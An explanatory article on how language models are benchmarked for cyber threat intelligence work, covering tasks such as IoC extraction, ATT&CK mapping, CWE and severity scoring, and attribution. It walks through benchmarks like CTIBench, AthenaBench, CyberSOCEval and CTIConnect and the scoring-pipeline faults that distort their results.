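# Language models in cyber threat intelligence: benchmark scores and readiness for deployment

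## Threat intelligence work and the claims made from a test score

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, which analysts collect and interpret so that defenders can act on it. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a bare list of suspicious addresses is threat information, and it becomes intelligence once someone has analysed it or added enough context to support a decision. Language models now do part of this work, and researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers and scoring rules. But a hospital or bank that reads a benchmark score wants to know whether the model would help its own security staff, and that depends a good deal on their daily work.

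### One incident in four stages

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides CTI work into four stages (contextualization, attribution, prediction and mitigation) and illustrates them with an attack on a healthcare network. Computers on the network start sending traffic to newly registered domains. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, reviews alerts and responds to intrusions, notices the traffic in its telemetry, the records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity. The telemetry in this case is a proxy log, which lists the web connections leaving the network.

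At first the log shows only that some machines contacted some odd domains. The analysts add context by looking the domains up in earlier reports, which link them to QakBot, a piece of Windows malware. Such a domain is an indicator of compromise (IoC), a concrete trace of an attack. Other IoCs include IP addresses and file hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents). QakBot has existed since at least 2008 and began as a tool for stealing banking passwords. By the time CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI published the advisory *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), it had become a network of infected machines that criminals used to deliver other malware, and they often sold access to those machines. According to the advisory, QakBot adds an entry to the Windows registry so that it starts again after a reboot, but it deletes the entry while running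 and restores it just before a restart. The absence of this entry on a running machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine is clean.

Analysts record behaviour like this in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE ATT&CK's *Get Started* defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of carrying it out. Each technique has its own identifier. QakBot's use of ordinary web traffic to reach its control servers is T1071.001, and the registry entry is T1547.001; both are listed in MITRE ATT&CK's *QakBot* (2021). The catalogue is too large for anyone to memorise. The October 2026 version has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

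The next step is attribution, which means deciding which group or campaign is behind the attack. The analysts in the example connect the reused servers to TA577, which MITRE ATT&CK's *TA577* (2024) classes as an initial access broker, a group that breaks into networks and passes the access on to others. The malware alone would not be enough to identify the group, because MITRE ATT&CK lists three groups that have used QakBot (TA551, TA577 and Storm-1811), and TA577 has also spread two other malware families, Pikabot and Latrodectus. The analysts need more specific evidence, such as servers that appeared in an earlier TA577 campaign. TA577 also sends its malicious messages as replies inside existing email threads, but this is weaker evidence because other attackers do the same. Even if the analysts identify the group that broke in, a different group may later demand a ransom.

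The team then uses past cases to predict the next step. It expects Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals use to control machines by hand, followed by ransomware. CISA and the FBI describe the same pattern and name Conti, REvil and Black Basta among the ransomware that has followed QakBot infections. Such a forecast is useful mainly for directing threat hunting, the search through telemetry for attacks that triggered no alert. The SOC can look for Cobalt Strike on machines that still seem uncompromised.

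The last stage is mitigation. The team writes Sigma rules, which are detection rules for log data in a common text format, and gives higher priority to patching its Microsoft Exchange email servers. Trend Micro's *Squirrelwaffle Exploits ProxyShell and ProxyLogon to Hijack Email Chains* documents intrusions in 2021 in which attackers used flaws in unpatched Exchange servers to reply inside genuine email threads. The replies linked to a spreadsheet that downloaded QakBot, which then contacted its control server. The messages travelled only between internal mailboxes, so they did not pass through the filters on incoming mail.

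Deciding which patch comes first requires a few more terms. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, identified by a CVE number. One of the Exchange flaws is CVE-2021-26855. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2021-26855*, gives its type as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on the outsider's behalf. CWE is the catalogue of such weakness types. The entry also has two ratings under CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity from 0 to 10. They differ because NIST's analysts judged that the flaw could seriously disrupt the server's availability and Microsoft judged that it could not. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2021-26855* shows the score dropping from 9.8 to 9.1 in December 2023, when Microsoft added its rating. Neither score measures risk, as NVD's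 *Vulnerability Metrics* points out, and a 9.8 for this flaw matters little to a hospital that has no Exchange server.

Some CTI teams write reports for other organizations instead of defending a network of their own. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such team at a large technology company. Its analysts triage incoming articles, discarding irrelevant ones and ranking the rest. They then draft a report on each incident with IoCs, ATT&CK techniques, a timeline and mitigations. As they write, they search for further evidence until they find nothing substantial to add. Each incident typically takes several hours.

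### What language models do in this work

Researchers have applied language models to three families of task, which differ most obviously in what goes into the model.

In threat analysis the input is prose, such as an advisory, a news article or a vendor's report. The model pulls out the IoCs, assigns ATT&CK identifiers to the behaviour described in the text, names the likely group, estimates a severity score or writes a summary. The hospital's analysts were mostly doing this kind of work when they looked up the domains and weighed TA577 against the alternatives.

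In vulnerability detection, the model reads source code, which may be a single function or a whole project, and judges whether it contains a vulnerability. The model may also have to give the CWE type or the location. Software companies, open-source maintainers and outside researchers do this work. The hospital would not do it for Exchange, because Microsoft holds the code.

Intrusion detection and investigation both use telemetry. In detection, the model labels each network connection or log entry as an attack or as harmless. In an investigation, it starts from one suspicious event and reconstructs what happened around it. This usually requires an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as database queries. Given the first odd domain, an agent at the hospital might query the proxy log for other machines that contacted it, check which programs ran on those machines, and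 search the mail logs for the message that started the intrusion.

### Counting the errors

Many tests in all three families compare the items a model flagged with the items it should have flagged. Suppose the hospital's SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day and 20 of them come from real attacks. A model sorts them as follows.

| | Model flags it | Model clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
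| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the model flagged, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flagged, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, 16 of 65, or about 25%. If half the alerts in a test set were attacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 94%.

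F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.38. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.52, but F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are this rare. The model sorted 947 of the 1,000 alerts correctly, fewer than the 980 a program would have got right by clearing every alert.

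The same arithmetic applies when a model extracts IoCs from a report, except that the false positive rate has no clear meaning. Calculating it would require counting all the words the model correctly left out, and there is no sensible way to do that. Researchers therefore report precision, recall and F1.

### From a score to a decision

School and professional examiners faced this problem long before language models were tested. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed treating the reasoning from a test score to a statement or action as an argument, and validating the test by asking how plausible that argument is. *Validation of educational assessments* divides this reasoning into separate inferences, each supported by its own kind of evidence, such as careful wording of the items, adequate sampling of the subject, or an authentic setting. For language models in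 security work, the argument needs four claims.

1. The scoring is sound.
2. The task resembles the work.
3. The result holds on cases that the model has not seen.
4. The error rate is tolerable in the role the organisation has in mind.

The Exchange flaw shows how the first claim can fail. If the answer key for a severity test lists 9.8, a model that answers 9.1 loses the mark even though it agrees with Microsoft. A model can also lose a mark because the marking program misreads an unusual answer format. Errors in the key or the marking can lower a score as well as raise it.

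On the second claim, Chen and colleagues object to multiple-choice tests because analysts almost never attribute a breach by choosing among options A, B and C. The hospital's analysts, for example, had no short list that included TA577. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a matter of content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole of a skill or only the part that is easy to measure. It distinguishes this from predictive validity, which is whether the score forecasts performance in real use. Resemblance to the job supports a test's content validity, but only data from the job can show that the test predicts performance. A mismatch between test and job may also make a model look worse than it is, for instance when the model is tested without the search tools that every analyst has.

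The third claim is hard to support because the field publishes so much. Both the ATT&CK entry that ties QakBot to TA577 and the CISA and FBI advisory are on the open web. A model trained on those pages may answer questions about QakBot from memory and still fail on new malware. Threats also change. CISA and FBI counted 853 relay machines in QakBot's network in June 2023 and noted that the set changed frequently. Two months later, an international police operation took over the network. A test set collected before the takeover describes a network that no longer exists in that form.

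Evidence for the first three claims does not also support the fourth. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes evidence for an interpretation of a benchmark from evidence for a deployment criterion. Many buyers have only the first kind. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that organisations without evaluation staff rely on whatever figures are available, which can look rigorous but give little guidance about where a particular deployment will fail.

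An organisation's own records will not necessarily solve the problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, from the case of automated driving, that operational data may not answer important questions about a system unless someone designed the collection to answer them. SOC tickets have this weakness. They cover only the alerts that somebody opened and omit attacks that nobody noticed, so the tickets alone cannot be used to calculate recall.

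### Three roles, three kinds of evidence

Deployment readiness means evidence that a system performs well enough in a stated role, on the user's own data, with a stated amount of human review. The amount of review changes which errors matter.

When a model drafts for an analyst, the analyst can correct the draft. The useful evidence is therefore how many mistakes remain after the analyst's review and how much time the draft saves once checking is counted. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. An analyst can check a doubtful ATT&CK identifier against the source in a minute, but has to reread the whole source to notice a missing IoC, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

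When a model filters alerts, analysts see only the ones it passes. In the example above, it cuts the day's alerts from 1,000 to 65 but removes four attacks. The figure to ask for is recall on the organisation's own alerts, at their natural base rate, which requires people to check a sample of what the model dismissed. Whether four misses are acceptable depends on how the team handled alerts before it had the filter. A team that had time to read only 200 of the 1,000 alerts, picked at random, would expect to find four of the twenty attacks; with the filter it can find sixteen. A team that already read every alert carefully could miss more attacks with the filter than without it.

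When a model acts without review, each of the 49 false alarms blocks an address or cuts a laboratory computer off from the hospital's network. CISA and FBI published dozens of IP addresses linked to QakBot, some of which investigators first saw in 2020, and advised organisations to vet them before blocking anything. The addresses were already inactive by then, and QakBot's operators had relied heavily on hosting companies that lease out servers, so an old address may since have passed to a harmless customer. Evidence for this role has to cover the precision of each type of action, the harm done by the worst mistakes and the time it takes to undo them. If the system acts only when the model is confident, it also needs evidence of calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. An attacker who knows that the blocking is automatic can try to trigger it,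 so the test data should include traces planted to mislead the model.

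## Question-and-answer tests of threat knowledge

The simplest way to test what a model knows about threats is to ask it questions with known answers. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) turned public catalogues and vendors' reports into five such tasks, which other researchers have since reused and corrected.

### The five tasks of CTIBench

The largest task has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Alam and colleagues had GPT-4o write four-option questions from pages of ATT&CK, the CWE catalogue and various standards. They checked about 3,000 of these against the source pages, discarded questions with more than one right answer and corrected wrong answer keys. More than 90% of the remaining questions come from ATT&CK or CWE. Each correct answer earns one mark, so random guessing scores 25% on average. One question is which ATT&CK mitigation helps to stop attackers with low permissions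 from creating or using system services. The options are endpoint behaviour prevention, malware detection, privileged account management and restricted file permissions, and the answer key gives privileged account management. All five models in the 2024 evaluation missed this question and 292 others.

In the second task, the model reads the description of a vulnerability and names its CWE type. The task has 1,000 descriptions, all from 2024, and more than 900 possible types. Only the exact identifier counts as correct. One example, which Alam and colleagues take from MITRE's guidance, describes a media program's XML parser as vulnerable to an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". In the guidance, a text search for "XXE" leads to the answer, CWE-611 (Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference).

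In the severity task, the model reads another 1,000 descriptions and fills in a CVSS vector for each, a string of eight ratings from which a fixed formula computes a score. The marking program converts the model's vector and the reference vector to scores and takes the difference. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw easily over the network, with no account and no help from a user, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The reference vector for this flaw gives a score of 9.8. If the model's vector is the same except that it rates availability as unaffected, its score is 9.1, an error of 0.7. NIST's and Microsoft's scores for the Exchange flaw also differed by 0.7.

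For technique extraction, the model reads a description of a piece of malware and lists every ATT&CK technique in it. The prompt includes the full list of technique identifiers. The task has only 60 descriptions. One covers Janicab, a Mac trojan that uses four techniques: it records audio, takes screenshots, uses a scheduled job to stay on the machine and carries a valid Apple developer signature. A model that found three of them and added a wrong one would have 75% precision and 75% recall, giving an F1 of 0.75.

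The attribution task is smaller still, with 50 vendor reports. Alam and colleagues replaced the names of the group and its malware campaigns in each report with placeholders, then asked who was responsible. An answer is correct if a chain of known aliases connects it to the right group. It is "plausible" if the chain also passes through groups that MITRE lists as related. GPT-4 named APT35 for a report about MuddyWater, and this counted as plausible because the two Iranian groups behave similarly, though a security team would call it a wrong attribution. The plausible score is generous because the chain can have any number of links.

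GPT-4 Turbo led or tied on every task except severity, where Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average error, 1.09 points. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, scored 61% on the quiz, against 71% for GPT-4, but its F1 on technique extraction was only 0.16, against GPT-4's 0.64. Telling the models to reason before answering the quiz hardly changed GPT-4's score and lowered Llama 3 8B's to 56%. Alam and colleagues suspect that the quiz mostly tests memory.

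### Newer data and harder scoring

Because fixed questions go out of date quickly in this field, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tasks so that a program can refill them from ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database. Its vulnerabilities date from January to July 2025. It removed entries with duplicate or very short descriptions and, for the CWE task, kept only vulnerabilities with exactly one CWE type. For technique extraction, the model must now name one technique from a short scenario. In the published example, an attacker stops a server's endpoint protection, adds a working folder to its exclusion list and switches off event logging, and the answer is T1562. In a new task, the model must name the mitigations that ATT&CK recommends against a described attack.

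GPT-5 wrote the new quiz, which has five options per question. GPT-5 and Gemini Pro then answered every question, and people inspected only those that at least one model got wrong. They would therefore have missed an error in the answer key if both models gave the same wrong answer as the key. GPT-5 scored 92% on these questions, which it had written and helped to screen, and Alam and colleagues concede that it may have a modest advantage.

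The table shows the first published scores for GPT-4 alongside the AthenaBench results. The severity row gives the average error in CVSS points, so lower is better. The other rows give percentages or F1 scores on a 0–100 scale.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo, CTIBench | GPT-4, AthenaBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AthenaBench | GPT-5, AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 71.0 | 78.7 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
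| CVE to CWE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Severity (error) | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| ATT&CK techniques | 63.9 (F1) | 35.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Mitigations (F1) | not in the test | 15.1 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| Threat actor | 52.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

The makers of these models have since released stronger ones, so the table does not show how current models rank. The tests are still in use. For example, *MiST* (2026), a study of additional security training for language models, reports results on two CTIBench tasks and four AthenaBench tasks.

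AthenaBench publishes the severity result as an accuracy, which it calculates by dividing the average error by 7.7 (the range of scores in the data) and subtracting that from 1. GPT-5's average error of 1.12 points becomes 85.4%. A program that answered 6.1 for every vulnerability would get at least 49% on this scale, whatever the right answers were. An error of 1.12 points is also enough to move many vulnerabilities from "medium" to "high", which can change the order in which a team installs patches.

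Strong models have nearly the same scores in the CWE row. GPT-4o, which is not in the table, scored 71.3%, within half a point of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was far behind both on techniques. The answer key may be part of the reason that models of such different ability score alike. CWE types overlap (OS command injection is a subtype of command injection, for example), and a model that picks the broader type gets no credit. The attribution row uses only 100 reports, so GPT-5's score of 39% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

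*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiple-choice format but makes guessing much less likely to succeed. The team, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, wrote 609 questions about malware and 588 about 45 threat reports. For the malware questions, they ran malicious files in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and gave the model the resulting log of processes, files and network traffic. A question may have several right answers, and the model earns the mark only if it selects all of them and no others. Random guessing scores between 0.6% and 4.3% on the malware questions, depending on how the guesser picks, and under 3% on the threat reports.

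On the *CyberSOCEval* benchmark, models scored 23–34% on questions about malware and 43–53% on questions about threat reports. The malware scores first published were lower, at 15–28%, as Cyber Security News reported. Deason and colleagues corrected the results after Microsoft staff found a bug in the benchmark's code. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained less from doing so than they do in mathematics or coding.

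All-or-nothing marking understates how well the models know the material. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole set right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Deason and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score, which divides the number of options in both the model's answer and the answer key by the number in either. A model that picks two of three right options and no wrong ones gets 0.67 instead of zero. Which measure is fairer depends on how much review the answer will get.

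### What the format leaves out

Multiple-choice tests provide answer options, which the hospital's analysts did not have, and these help even a model with no knowledge of the threat. AthenaBench's sample quiz question is about the best containment step for KONNI, a malware family that modifies a Windows service called ComSysApp to load a malicious DLL (a program library). Of the five options, only the correct one mentions ComSysApp or a malicious DLL, so a careful reader could pick it without having heard of KONNI.

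The same thing happens in the CWE task, which has no answer options but often names the weakness in the description. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) treats a high score on this task as evidence of reasoning from documents rather than keyword matching. The sample items do not support this. AthenaBench's example describes a WordPress plugin as vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, and the answer is CWE-352 (Cross-Site Request Forgery). Other descriptions are surely harder, but an overall score does not show how many.

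These tests also give the model text selected in advance. In CyberSOCEval, the model receives the one report that contains the answer. AthenaBench's technique task narrows the text further, using descriptions that GPT-5 was instructed to limit to a single technique. An analyst reading a log must first find the relevant lines among thousands that record ordinary activity. Chen and colleagues built a test around the work these tests leave out, from sorting articles to drafting the report.

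Every question also has an answer. Each report in the attribution tasks describes a known group, so a model that replied "the evidence is insufficient" would score zero. In the hospital's case, though, the honest answer on the first day was that several groups use QakBot. CTIBench's plausible category is partly for reports that lack the detail to identify a group, yet a model still earns credit for naming one. Developers who tune a model to do well on these tests therefore teach it to guess when the evidence is insufficient.

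Finally, much of a model's score on these tests comes from remembering public catalogues. One CTIBench question asks how the ransomware Clop avoids detection in a sandbox. An analyst would rightly look this up, because ATT&CK changes between versions. Some researchers have tried to make multiple-choice questions depend less on recall. Meng and colleagues rewrote them as situations, such as a suspicious log entry that the model has to match to a technique. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) introduces a set of 200 multiple-choice questions and classifies 96% of them as needing reasoning, but the set is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the classification.

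### Closed book and open book

The first four of these omissions make a test easier than the job, at least for a model trained on the catalogues. A closed-book test can be harder than the job because the model must answer from memory, without sources.

Alam and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without web search on three AthenaBench tasks. With search, its attribution score rose from 39% to 63%, and its F1 on mitigations from 32.6% to 51.9%. Technique identification improved less, from 76.0% to 79.6%. The sample attribution item shows why search helps. It hides the group's name (APT41) but includes three malware names and several web addresses the attackers used, which an analyst would also search for.

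The gain from search on mitigation questions is more doubtful. In one scenario, an intruder plugs a remote-control device into a workstation. Without search, GPT-5 recommended network segmentation, so that nobody could reach the device from outside. With search, it recommended limiting hardware installation and linked to the ATT&CK page on the intruder's technique. The answer key comes from ATT&CK and has the second answer, so segmentation scored no points, though it would be a sensible precaution in many hospitals. Part of the gain therefore comes from finding the page the answer key was taken from.

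The fullest comparison comes from a benchmark introduced in *CTIARENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues). The paper criticises earlier tests for being closed-book and ignoring the knowledge bases that analysts use. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in August 2026, expands the benchmark to 1,860 questions and draws on CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack patterns called CAPEC, and 321 vendor reports. It tests ten models on 691 of the questions. In the plain set-up, a search program supplies the passages worded most like the question. In the tailored set-up, the system first translates the question into the catalogue's vocabulary, splits a passage into single actions, or matches the different names that vendors use for one group. The table gives GPT-5's score in each set-up, with the average of all ten models in brackets. The first three rows are F1 scores,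 and in the last two GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Task | Closed book | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.75 (0.67) | 0.99 (0.97) |
| Report to ATT&CK techniques | 0.83 (0.54) | 0.74 (0.54) | 0.90 (0.60) |
| Report to CWE types | 0.64 (0.44) | 0.60 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.57) |
| Profile of a threat actor | not tested | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.66 (0.64) |
| Lineage of a malware family | not tested | 0.36 (0.35) | 0.39 (0.39) |

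Giving a model sources to search does not always improve its answers. With plain retrieval, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got worse at finding ATT&CK techniques in reports, with Gemini falling from 0.63 to 0.56. Cheng and colleagues explain that each irrelevant catalogue entry the search returns can end up in the answer as a wrong technique. Better search reversed the decline for GPT-5 but barely helped Gemini. Combining information from several reports remained difficult in every set-up. Buyers therefore need results for the model together with its search system, since retrieval can improve or worsen the same model's performance.

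The first row shows the most striking result, but it is also the least reliable. Without retrieval, GPT-5 scored 71.6% on this task in AthenaBench, and GPT-4o scored 71.3% there but 0.08 in CTIConnect. Both tests describe the task as reading a vulnerability's description and naming its CWE type. A model's knowledge cannot differ that much between the two tests, so the gap must come from the choice of items, the wording of the prompt or the scoring. The CTIConnect paper is also inconsistent with itself, because its breakdown of this task by date gives 0.97 and 1.00 for plain retrieval, but no model exceeds 0.75 in the main results. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the jump from 0.10 to 0.97 is poor evidence of how much retrieval helps.

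### What the tests are good for

A program can mark thousands of answers to these tests without an analyst, and it applies the same rule to every model. Deason and colleagues chose multiple choice for this reason and accepted some loss of realism. Outsiders can also check the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* publishes five models' answers to each of 5,483 items, so a researcher who suspects that the answer key is wrong on an item can see which models it affected.

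Question-and-answer tests are useful for eliminating weak models, provided that the buyer looks at the right task. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 74.7% on AthenaBench's quiz, only four points behind GPT-4, but 5.6% on technique identification. A model that cannot identify a technique from a clear three-sentence description is unlikely to find it in a long report, so a buyer could reject the model without further trials. A low attribution score without a search tool is weaker grounds for rejection, because adding one might raise the score, as it did for GPT-5.

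A high score on these tests is limited evidence that a model is ready for deployment. Deason and colleagues warn against treating their accuracy figures as forecasts of performance in production, and suggest that organisations build test sets from their own data. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, cites Chen and colleagues' results as evidence that scores on structured CTI tests do not predict performance on open-ended analytical work. The gap is clearest in threat hunting. In the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026), where models have to find attacks in the evidence without a question to guide them, the best model reached the passing standard on 5 of 13 tactics.

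## How a model's answers become a score

The gap between GPT-4o's scores on the CWE tasks of AthenaBench and CTIConnect may come from the evaluation pipeline, which is everything that turns a dataset and a model into a score: the prompt, the generation settings, the program that finds the answer in the output, the marking rule and the averaging. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined the pipelines of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total. In April and May 2026 they ran ten models on all eight benchmarks, ranging from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small models with extra security training. They found 15 recurring faults, and every benchmark had at least two.

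### Five stages

The audit writes a score as a chain of functions:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The chain runs from the inside out, starting with the dataset D. P puts each question into a prompt. I is inference, where the model m generates text under certain settings. E extracts an answer from that text and marks it, and A combines the marks into one number. A fault at any stage affects the final score, even if every later stage works properly.

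A dataset fault can be a simple arithmetic error. One question in RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, is about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The answer key gives 60 bytes instead of 52, so a model that answers correctly loses the mark.

CyberMetric is a multiple-choice test whose prompt ends with an instruction to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a security-trained model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. It scored 85.2% in a standardised pipeline that the auditors built to replace the original pipelines.

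The script for another quiz, SecEval, limits each answer to five tokens (word fragments). The cloud service that ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests and returned error messages. The script stored these messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. The letter it found matched the correct answer by chance in a few cases, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. When the limit was raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

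RedSage-Bench also has an extraction problem. Its software marks each output under three rules, none of which is official. Primus-Merged, another security-trained model, often gave the right letter and then explained it. It scored 0.3% under the rule that the output must match the key exactly, and 80.0% under the rule that the output only has to begin with the right letter.

Averaging or comparing percentages is misleading when their denominators differ. Gemma-4 scored 100% on CTIBench's CWE task and 9.5% on SecEval, but the first figure counts only the answers that the program could read, while the second counts every question. In the standardised pipeline, the order reverses, with 70.9% on the CWE task and 78.3% on SecEval.

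Anyone repeating a published test has to guess many of these settings. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation omitted 36 of them and contradicted the released code on another eight.

### Two readable answers out of 1,000

The 100% deserves a closer look. Gemma-4's outputs contained a CWE number for only two of the task's 1,000 descriptions. Another 945 contained text but no CWE number (one was the same string of digits over and over), and the rest were empty. Both readable answers were right. Let c be the number of correct answers, v the number of readable ones and n the number of questions:

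- correct over readable: c/v = 2/2 = 100%
- correct over all: c/n = 2/1,000 = 0.2%

CTIBench's released code uses the first rule. The second prevents a model from raising its score by leaving questions unanswered, but it gives an even worse estimate of Gemma-4's knowledge of weakness types. The standardised pipeline, which uses different generation settings and extracts answers differently, gives the same model 70.9% on the same questions. Measured against that score, the first rule's 100% is 29 points too high and the second rule's 0.2% is 71 points too low. No marking rule can recover an answer that the model never wrote, so the only remedy is to run the test again.

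The score on AthenaBench's severity task also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. The benchmark's code drops every answer without a readable CVSS vector, and Gemma-4 scored 85.4% on the rest. When the auditors kept the dropped answers and gave each one the maximum error of 10 points, the score fell to zero, which implies that at least about three quarters of the vectors were unreadable. Gemma-4 scored 87.8% in the standardised pipeline, so the original score happened to be close even though it ignored most of the answers.

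Evaluations outside security also differ in how they score answers that their software cannot read. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, which makes almost no difference because its software could read 99.9% of all answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models that read or write compressed text, counts them as wrong. In one comparison, a Claude Sonnet model seemed to gain five points from compression, but the gain came from the extraction, because the software had found an answer in only 3.7% of the uncompressed outputs. The failure rate also depends heavily on the model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching software failed on 98.7% of one model's answers to an easy science test and on almost none of some other models' answers. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of unreadable answers is reported with it.

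### Errors in both directions

Pipeline errors can raise or lower a score. The table compares scores from the original pipelines, which the auditors ran or reconstructed, with scores from the standardised pipeline.

| Model and task | Original | Standardised | Main fault in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 82.0% | Token limit too low for the service |
| Foundation-Sec, CyberMetric | 1.0% | 85.2% | Placeholder in the prompt |
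| Gemma-4, CTIBench CWE task | 100.0% | 70.9% | Unreadable answers left out |
| Llama-3.3, CTIBench attribution | 70.0% | 38.0% | Credit for related groups |
| GPT-5.4, CTIBench quiz | 78.3% | 78.5% | None of note |

Standardising raised the ten models' average score on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 points on CTIBench and 32.9 on CyberMetric. These increases do not show that published scores are generally too low. The averages leave out CTIBench's attribution task, where the original marking is generous. The "original" scores also come from the auditors' own runs, often of models that did not exist when the scripts were written. If a script had produced a score of 0.3% for its first users, they would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

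The scoring faults also affected some models more than others. On CTIBench's quiz and CWE task, correcting them changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by half a point at most, while Llama-3.3 and several security-trained models often gave answers that the original programs could not parse. Comparisons among strong models on those two tasks are therefore fairly reliable, but a comparison between a large general model and a small specialist may depend mostly on which one followed the answer format.

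### Questions and answer keys

Repairing the software does not fix every fault. Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of 2,155 questions into those that test recall and those that need analysis. The models classed over 95% of the questions from RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, SecBench and the computer-security part of MMLU (a general knowledge test) as recall, and over 95% of those from AthenaBench as analysis. The sorting instructions defined analysis generously, since they included mapping a vulnerability to its CWE type even where the description names the weakness.

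To find errors in the answer keys, the team flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same option and that option differed from the key. GPT-5.4, with access to official sources such as the National Vulnerability Database, then checked 998 of them. It judged 238 keys wrong (23.8%) and 653 correct. In the remaining cases, the answer was unclear or neither the key nor the models' shared answer was right. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

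The 23.8% covers only the questions the team checked, which were those where models' answers differed from the key. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5% of all the questions, but the true rate could be well above that, since the method misses any error that the models share with the key. Some wrong keys are also not careless mistakes. For CVE-2021-42141, one of the vulnerabilities CTIBench asks about, the key follows NIST's rating of high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The description mentions only denial of service, and CISA's rating, which most of the models matched, counts damage to availability alone.

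### Which model comes first

A buyer may care more about which model is best than about the exact score. In the audit, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark when the pipeline changed. GPT-5.4 did not, but only because the team ranked it on SecEval by its repaired score. Ranked by its raw score of 0.3%, it would have risen from last place to first.

Rankings changed most on MMLU's 100 computer-security questions. In the original pipeline, three security-trained models took the top three places. In the standardised one, they came sixth, eighth and ninth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 shared the best score. Random variation in which questions were chosen does not explain the changes, although 100 questions is a small sample. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions at random 5,000 times, every move of three or more places, on any benchmark,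 kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

Tests of the same skill can also rank models differently. CTIBench and AthenaBench each have a severity task and an attribution task, and their rankings differ on both. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Between the two benchmarks, tau was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the two severity rankings ordered about 29 pairs the same way and about 16 differently.

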